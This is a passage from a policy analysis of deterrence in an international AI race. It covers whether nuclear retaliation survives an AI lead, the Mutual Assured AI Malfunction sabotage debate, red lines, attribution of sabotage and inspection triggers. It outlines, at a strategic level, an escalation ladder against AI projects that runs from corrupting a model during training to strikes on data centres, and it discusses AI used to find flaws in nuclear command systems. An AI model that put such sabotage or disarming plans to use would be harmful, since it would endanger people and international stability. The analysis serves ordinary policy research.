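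AI could provide some forms of power without factories, such as by finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, breaking its codes or planning better than its generals. Pruet and colleagues describe military situations in which an attractive first move leads to disaster several decisions later. A side that plans far enough ahead can set such traps for an opponent that does not, so a small improvement in planning could bring a sudden military gain if it lets a side see far enough ahead to set them. A rival that expected such a gain would have more reason to attack first, as in the models of preventive war.

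Digital power alone could let a state escape some punishments. If it could disrupt its rivals' banks and power grids at will, it might deter them from imposing an embargo. Deterring retaliation by attacking a rival's nuclear forces would be much harder, because those forces exist to respond to such an attack.

### Whether nuclear retaliation would survive

A nuclear-armed victim can still punish a defector that has won the AI race, unless the defector can destroy or block almost all of the victim's weapons. In the model of a race between attribution and advantage, s is the share of the punishment that the victim can still inflict.

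The blogger pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make it possible to disarm a nuclear power. This would require better surveillance, more accurate weapons and large missile defences, all based on known technologies that today cost too much or take too long to deploy at the necessary scale. If AI did most of the design and engineering, costs could fall by orders of magnitude. In a scenario set in the mid-2030s, the essay estimates that a country would be able to disarm a nuclear power two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI.

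Better ways to find submarines would weaken nuclear deterrence the most, since a submarine at sea is the hardest part of an arsenal to attack. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at today's pace, and the last of the new American submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. The example is not a forecast, but it shows how far military planning could fall behind. Pruet and colleagues note that AI-assisted work on one promising material for such sensors has produced no confirmed breakthrough.

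In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by contrast, Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could neutralize a large nuclear arsenal before its owner noticed and intervened. A country can make its nuclear command systems hard to hack by keeping them physically separate from other networks. More exotic methods of disabling the weapons would probably miss some, and Delaney thinks dozens might survive.

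Stopping every warhead in a large nuclear arsenal would be very hard. Suppose a hypothetical country has 600 warheads, and an attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average six would get through, and the chance of stopping all 600 would be only about 1 in 400. Even with a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, the attacker would have only about a 55% chance of stopping them all. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real arsenal.

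The calculation depends on the warheads failing independently. One flaw in a shared command system might disable all of them at once, and an AI that was very good at finding flaws might find it. This is a reason to have several kinds of weapon with different weaknesses. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different means of retaliation instead of trying to patch existing ones. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve an ability to respond, though at the risk of an arms race.

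Pimpale's case also requires a large building programme. Rivals might notice thousands of new interceptors or satellites and respond by keeping more submarines at sea, raising their level of alert or building more warheads. Pimpale concedes that an openly prepared attack would give rivals a chance to respond, and that preserving the ability to retaliate is usually easier than defending against retaliation. But an attacker with much better AI could counter each response more quickly, or try to disguise its preparations.

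The estimate of two to five years is therefore best read as optimistic for the attacker. It also comes from one independent writer, who notes that much of the information needed for a full quantitative analysis is secret. The doubters have a stronger case for the first few years after a leap than for the long run. If one country's military research stayed a century ahead for decades, past experience would be a poor guide to what its rivals could keep safe.

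A surviving arsenal restores deterrence only if its owner knows whom to punish and is willing to do so. Generous and colleagues warn that AI might produce weapons that are very hard to trace, such as germs with a long delay before symptoms appear, or disinformation that hides an attacker's identity. A defector that used such weapons could escape retaliation without disarming its rivals.

The defector also has to decide what losses it can bear. Delaney distinguishes an advantage that lets its holder prevail from an overwhelming one that lets it prevail with negligible losses. A country that could defeat any rival but might lose several cities would have only the first kind. If it cares about those cities, the threat of losing them can still deter it.

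### A rival close behind

A leap in AI gives its owner a decisive advantage only if nobody else makes a similar leap soon afterwards. Delaney points out that no level of AI automatically gives supremacy to whoever reaches it a week before a rival, because supremacy depends on the gap between them. If China's AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, the United States could not use its AI to dominate China, and the same holds with the countries reversed.

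A short delay can become a large gap when progress speeds up. Suppose the leader's pace of progress rises by a constant percentage each month and reaches ten times today's pace after eighteen months. A rival follows the same path seven months behind, which is pimpale's estimate of the current American lead over China. When the leader reaches the tenfold pace, the rival is behind by almost four years of progress at today's pace. The gap keeps growing until the leader's research starts to slow, and then the rival can start to close it.

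Four years of progress may not be decisive. North Korea is decades behind the United States in most military technology, and its nuclear weapons still make an American attack very dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that if AI does not bring domination, the losers of the race may catch up in time and be able to resist the winner by acting together.

The follower might catch up sooner by stealing the leader's models, which could keep the gap small even late in a leap. But it would need enough chips to use them. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might leave it behind even with the same models as the United States.

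Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to catch up. Pimpale attributes the similar abilities of today's leading AI companies largely to researchers who change jobs and take what they know with them. A covert project would try to stop such leaks. A rival that had honoured an agreement to pause would also have to detect the violation and restart its own programme before it could begin to catch up, so any delay in detection would add directly to the defector's lead.

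### Ranges for the three steps

The ranges below combine the published estimates with judgement about what those estimates leave out. The first step starts from the AI of late 2026, and each later step starts when the previous one ends.

| Step | Plausible time | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI does AI research without people | 2 to more than 10 years | Moderate for rapid progress so far; weak for any date |
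| Automated research produces a large lead | Less than 1 year to several years, or never | Weak: models agree that a leap is possible, but nobody has observed one |
| The lead defeats a rival without nuclear weapons | Months to several years | Very weak: mostly judgement about digital attacks and sanctions |
| The lead defeats a rival with a large nuclear arsenal | 2 to more than 10 years, or never | Very weak: one independent estimate, set against the slow pace of past weapons programmes |

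A defector that already had fully automated research might take a year and a half to reach the tenfold pace and another two to five years to escape nuclear retaliation. That is three and a half to six and a half years in all, though it could start building weapons before it reached the tenfold pace. Against a rival that could only impose sanctions, the same defector might need less than two years. These estimates are for a project with ample computing power, such as one in a declared data centre. A project with only hidden chips would take longer at every step that depends on experiments.

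## The debate over deterring AI projects by sabotage

A government that expects to identify a defector too late to punish it could try to sabotage the project instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence will face sabotage by its rivals, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that foresees this may decide not to try. The debate over MAIM rests on argument and analogy, because no state has yet had to choose between sabotaging such a bid and accepting it.

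### How the threat would work

MAIM deals with the problem of late punishment by relying on sabotage that reaches the data centre before the project succeeds, whereas an embargo has to hurt a defector that may already have won. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls such sabotage preemption and compares it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM also answers the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that nobody in the AGI race can threaten a second strike, because it doesn't require one.

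Sabotage could also have a much shorter response delay than an embargo. Spies and military hackers can prepare access to a rival's data centres years in advance, while allies usually start negotiating an embargo only after they have seen the evidence. Suppose a project needs twelve months to gain a decisive advantage. If an embargo takes three months to agree and take effect, the state trying to stop the project must be sure of its case by the end of the ninth month. If prepared sabotage takes a week, that state has until almost the end of the twelfth. It still has to find the project and establish its purpose, which took most of the time in the nuclear and biological cases.

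The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly severe steps, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training. Open cyberattacks come next, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a similar ladder that includes attacks on the supply of AI chips. Starting with the milder steps gives the defector chances to back down.

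Hendrycks and Khoja think today's AI projects are easy targets. The leading ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

For MAIM to remain stable, governments would have to meet several conditions:

- They tell each other which projects they would treat as threats and how they would escalate.
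- They keep their spying and sabotage good enough for the threat to be believable.
- They build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals see a bid for dominance.
- They eventually accept inspections that can tell a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers.

The fourth condition requires each government to leave some of its most valuable property open to attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty similarly limited defences so that each superpower stayed vulnerable to the other's missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect the arrangement to last indefinitely. They hope it would hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to a system they can verify.

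### Seeing a project in time

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misjudge each other's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and sabotage a harmless programme. It might also overlook a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had won.

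Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest signs of AI progress to watch, but Arnold points out that progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and uses of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending much less than its American competitors. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. The example supports his point about algorithms, although DeepSeek itself published the model, and it did not put China ahead. A government trying to hide a decisive advance would reveal less to its rivals, and might spread false information to make its progress look slower.

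Monitoring is also harder in some countries than in others. American intelligence agencies would have to penetrate companies with close ties to a secretive state. China has so far benefited from weak security at American companies, but it has to follow at least a dozen developers, some with many sites. A spy who monitors a project can also steal from it, so the monitoring that MAIM needs might itself provoke a confrontation.

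Arnold worries most about speed. He cites Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. A government that suspected its rival was close to a breakthrough could wait for better information or attack at once. The rival would know this, and might attack first to protect its project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. The estimates in the previous section also favour months over days, but they come from models with very uncertain inputs. The time available for sabotage is shorter than the leap itself, because it starts only when a rival notices the leap. If the leap takes six months and a rival notices after four, the rival has two months left.

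MAIM's defenders also answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but it does not show that MAIM would reduce the danger. A government with a sabotage plan ready, and a doctrine that justifies using it, might act on a false alarm that it would otherwise have waited out. Inspections could prevent such mistakes, which is why much of the case for MAIM depends on inspections, its last condition.

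### Unclear red lines

A threat of sabotage also needs a red line, an act that would trigger the sabotage. Hendrycks has suggested a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion". David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), doubts that this line would work. He argues that rivals must be able to monitor a red line, and that a defector must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it. In his view, waiting for fully automated research means reacting as late as possible.

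Developers will also approach the line gradually. When Anthropic reported that AI was doing about a quarter of its research, nobody treated this as a provocation. AI that did 95% of the work would make research twenty times as fast, by the arithmetic in the previous section, if nothing else held it back. A project could therefore gain a large lead while its owner truthfully said that people were still doing some of the work.

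A line based on what a model can do has other problems. Abecassis notes that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and that a model can become much more capable after its main training, for example when someone gives it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance, perhaps using a spy's account of what the developers think.

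Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct also work without defining it precisely. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to act against "AGI" would be too vague, but they expect governments to clarify their positions through talks and, if talks fail, through early, limited sabotage.

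The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, so the uncertainty is about how the United States would respond. With automated research, it is also unclear whether the forbidden act has taken place. A defector may believe it is still on the permitted side of a vague line when its rival has already decided to attack.

Abecassis also finds a circular argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which says the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. A state needs to know that its rival has crossed a line before it can credibly threaten sabotage, and it may not know without inspections. He sees no obvious way out except to threaten targets not clearly connected to dangerous AI, which other governments would probably resist as blackmail. The problem is smaller for large data centres that satellites can already see,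 because a rival could threaten one whose owner refused to explain it, but it remains for sites that rivals have not found.

### Delaying a project or defeating it

Even a government that found a project in time might only slow it down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so Abecassis expects them to notice interference and return to an earlier saved copy. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Malware would have more trouble with AI computers of different designs at several sites, and operators could cut the power before it spread to all of them. Missiles and drones would also have to hit enough of the sites.

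In tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not seen an exercise in which cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he calls this a limited sample.

Slowing a project may still be very useful. Suppose a project needs 12 months of uninterrupted work, and rivals set it back by four months on three occasions. It then takes 24 months, which gives the rivals another year to gather evidence, bring in allies or catch up. However, the first attack would probably lead the owner to improve its security, making later attacks harder.

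The threat of sabotage may not deter a government from starting an AI project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a government loses much the same thing by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. The threat therefore gives it little reason to give up voluntarily.

The incentive can be weak. In an invented example, a project costs $200 billion and rivals have a 90% chance of destroying it before it succeeds. A government that cares only about expected value will still go ahead if it thinks success is worth more than $2 trillion, which is less than a tenth of annual US GDP. If it values success at $10 trillion, its rivals would have to threaten a further loss of about $890 billion to deter it, perhaps by threatening to attack targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis warns that this would turn MAIM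 from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a much greater danger of escalation.

Leaders may be more cautious than this calculation assumes. Abecassis acknowledges that many would not risk a huge investment on a project that would almost certainly fail, even if the prize were large enough to justify the risk in theory. But fear of coming second could make them less cautious.

Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that MAIM would help even against a government determined to continue. The government would have to spend money and effort protecting the project, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if its rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. And if it ignored repeated warnings, other states would have better evidence of its intentions before they considered anything more drastic. These benefits are real, but they come from slowing and exposing a defector,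 and a sufficiently ambitious government might accept the delay and exposure.

### Willingness to attack

Fear of retaliation might also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that the Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

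The United States could also reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting US AI projects and making their progress hard to judge. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. A commenter who defended MAIM beneath their article conceded that threatening all-out retaliation was a plausible, though destabilizing, way around it.

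Governments also disagree about which side would be the aggressor. Training AI is a normal commercial activity today, while bombing a data centre is not. Rehman and colleagues describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this description fits the bid for dominance better. They regard sabotage as self-defence and expect norms to change once governments understand the stakes. But a government that believes its project is defensive would probably retaliate as if it were the victim.

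*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival, and sets out the factors that would make this more or less likely. Uncertainty is one of the hardest factors to assess. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary that an Argentine defence college republished, doubt about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size and timing.

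*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to expect states to refrain from attacking a rival's AI programme. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to eliminate a programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. However, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be especially likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

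If they are right, the threat of a major attack becomes most believable when the least time remains. A defector could expect several years in which its rivals were suspicious but not alarmed enough to act, and it might reasonably hope to finish before that changed.

Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe about AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who has not been told. But convincing leaders that superintelligence could bring dominance gives them a reason to attack. Jack Clark, discussing the RAND research in his newsletter Import AI (2025), describes this as a trap for people who advise governments on AI. He expects most people to answer that advisers should of course inform policymakers, but he thinks that answer is open to challenge.

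Experts disagree about whether slowing the race would reduce or increase these dangers. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve stability by bringing clarity sooner, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition invites disaster. If Kreps is right, years of mutual sabotage might prolong the period in which neither side knows where it stands.

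Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the need for sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances between rivals and greater resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient so that the United States can deter conflict without disrupting its own technological progress.

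A country that could withstand a rival's lead and still retaliate would not need to catch every covert project in time. Resilience therefore has the same effect as the surviving punishments in the earlier model. But a resilient AI industry is also harder to sabotage, which conflicts with MAIM's requirement that AI projects be vulnerable. Resilience also helps only if a country can prepare for the particular advantage its rival gains, which it may not be able to predict.

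### Identifying the saboteur

The victim of covert sabotage also has an attribution problem, because before it can retaliate it has to establish that somebody attacked the project and work out who. How long this takes depends on the kind of attack. The times below are judgements based partly on the attacks covered earlier.

| Attack on an AI project | Time to recognize it as an attack | Time to identify the attacker |
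|---|---|---|
| Covert interference with training | Days to more than a year | Months, years or never |
| Openly destructive cyberattack | Hours to days | Weeks to months |
| Explosion set by agents on the ground | Hours to days | Weeks to years |
| Missile or air strike | Minutes | Usually hours to days |

Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI deterrence would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence, partly because attacks would be harder to attribute if an advanced AI could imitate another country's methods and coding style. Defenders of AI deterrence answer that a physical attack on a data centre would be attributable. This is a safe assumption for a missile strike, but the Nord Stream explosions show that physical sabotage can remain unsolved for years.

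Hendrycks and Khoja go further and argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project can deter its owner whether or not the owner would ever learn who was responsible. This is correct as far as the defector's first decision goes, because a government that expects sabotage from somebody has less reason to build.

Attribution matters more once the sabotage begins, because the lower steps of the ladder are also meant as warnings. The Iranians could not have taken Stuxnet as a warning while they still blamed faulty parts. A saboteur who wants to warn a rival has to reveal that the failure was deliberate, perhaps through a private channel, and so gives up some of the protection of secrecy.

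A victim that does suspect sabotage may blame the wrong country. Suppose a large training run fails and, based on experience, there is a 10% chance that sabotage was the cause. If three foreign intelligence services are equally likely to have done it, the initial probability for each is about 3%. If evidence arrives at the rate assumed in the earlier sequential testing example, the victim would need almost thirteen months to become 95% sure which service was responsible. By then it might have abandoned the project or lost its lead.

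The saboteur's own plans determine how much this delay in attribution matters. A saboteur that only wants to stop others is as easy to punish after thirteen months as after one. But if it is also racing, it may finish its own project before it is identified. A government could delay its rival by six months, complete its own project in ten, and never face effective retaliation. The sabotage would then be part of a bid for decisive advantage, and it is the victim that would need quick attribution.

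Undiscovered sabotage could also lead to war by mistake. Rendall and colleagues warn that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then believe they had a good chance of winning.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Its ten most important priorities include a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of American AI. Most of the valuable systems belong to private companies, and the United States has not said how it would respond to an attack on them, so an adversary might conclude that the risk of attacking is acceptable.

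Gekker and colleagues report that the American government can usually trace major cyber operations, often to a specific group, but has more trouble producing proof that convinces the public. They recommend that the government decide in advance how it will act on its own judgement when the accused country denies responsibility. Under their proposal, it would keep the detailed plans secret and publish a shorter, less specific warning. They also caution that publicly naming AI assets as strategic could draw attention to both their value and their weakness.

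This strategy would make MAIM harder to sustain, because the more convincingly the United States threatens to punish sabotage, the less believable a Chinese threat to sabotage a dangerous American project becomes. The United States could make an exception for projects that broke an agreed limit, but it would then have to let other governments judge, at least in part, whether an American project had broken it.

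### Early and late triggers

Abecassis proposes moving the red line to an earlier stage that rivals can observe more easily, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to a similar solution. They say that if automated research proved too late a trigger, inspections could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins.

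An earlier trigger leaves more time but causes more false alarms, because many activities that could lead to a dangerous project never do. The table compares four possible triggers. Its times are rough judgements and assume that rivals notice each trigger promptly.

| Trigger | False alarms | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| A large new supply of advanced chips | Very many, since most chips have ordinary uses | Often years |
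| An undeclared computing site | Fewer, if an agreement requires states to declare such sites | Months to years |
| A dangerous capability in a model | Few if inspectors can test the model, many if they rely on spies | Weeks to months, or longer |
| Fully automated AI research | Few if inspectors can see the work | Days to years, depending on the speed of the leap |

Suppose a hidden project needs 24 months to finish. Satellites reveal an undeclared site in the sixth month, and a spy reports a dangerous capability in the twentieth. Governments need five months to confirm either report and stop the project, so they would have 13 months to spare if they acted on the satellite evidence but would be a month too late if they waited for the spy's report.

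Suppose rivals find twenty undeclared sites over several years, and only two contain forbidden projects. If the rivals attacked every site, they would hit eighteen whose owners were mining cryptocurrency, avoiding taxes or hiding ordinary military work. If they instead waited for signs of a dangerous capability, and the signs appeared at both forbidden projects and one innocent site, they would wrongly attack only one site, but they might act too late to stop either project.

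The rivals could use the early sign to demand an inspection. If the owners of both forbidden projects refuse, along with three others who have different secrets to protect, the probability that any one of these five sites hosts a forbidden project rises from 10% to 40%. This is too low to justify bombing under most confidence thresholds, but it could justify stopping chip deliveries while investigators look for more evidence. The rivals would then have many months to prepare sabotage and decide whether to use it.

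An agreement makes this approach much easier, because hiding a large site then violates the agreement whatever the computers are doing. Inspectors need to show only that the site exists, is large enough to require declaring, and was not declared. Without an agreement, a country that secretly builds a data centre has broken no promise, and a demand to inspect it will look like spying.

The agreed size would have to fall over time, because better hardware and algorithms would make smaller sites dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect these improvements to make any deterrence regime temporary. As the size falls, inspectors would have to consider more sites, most of them harmless, and false alarms would increase.

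An undeclared-site rule also misses a government that secretly uses a declared data centre for forbidden research. To detect this, its rivals would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside the data centre. Without these, they would have to wait for a leak or for a dangerous capability to appear, and by then the project might be only weeks from success.
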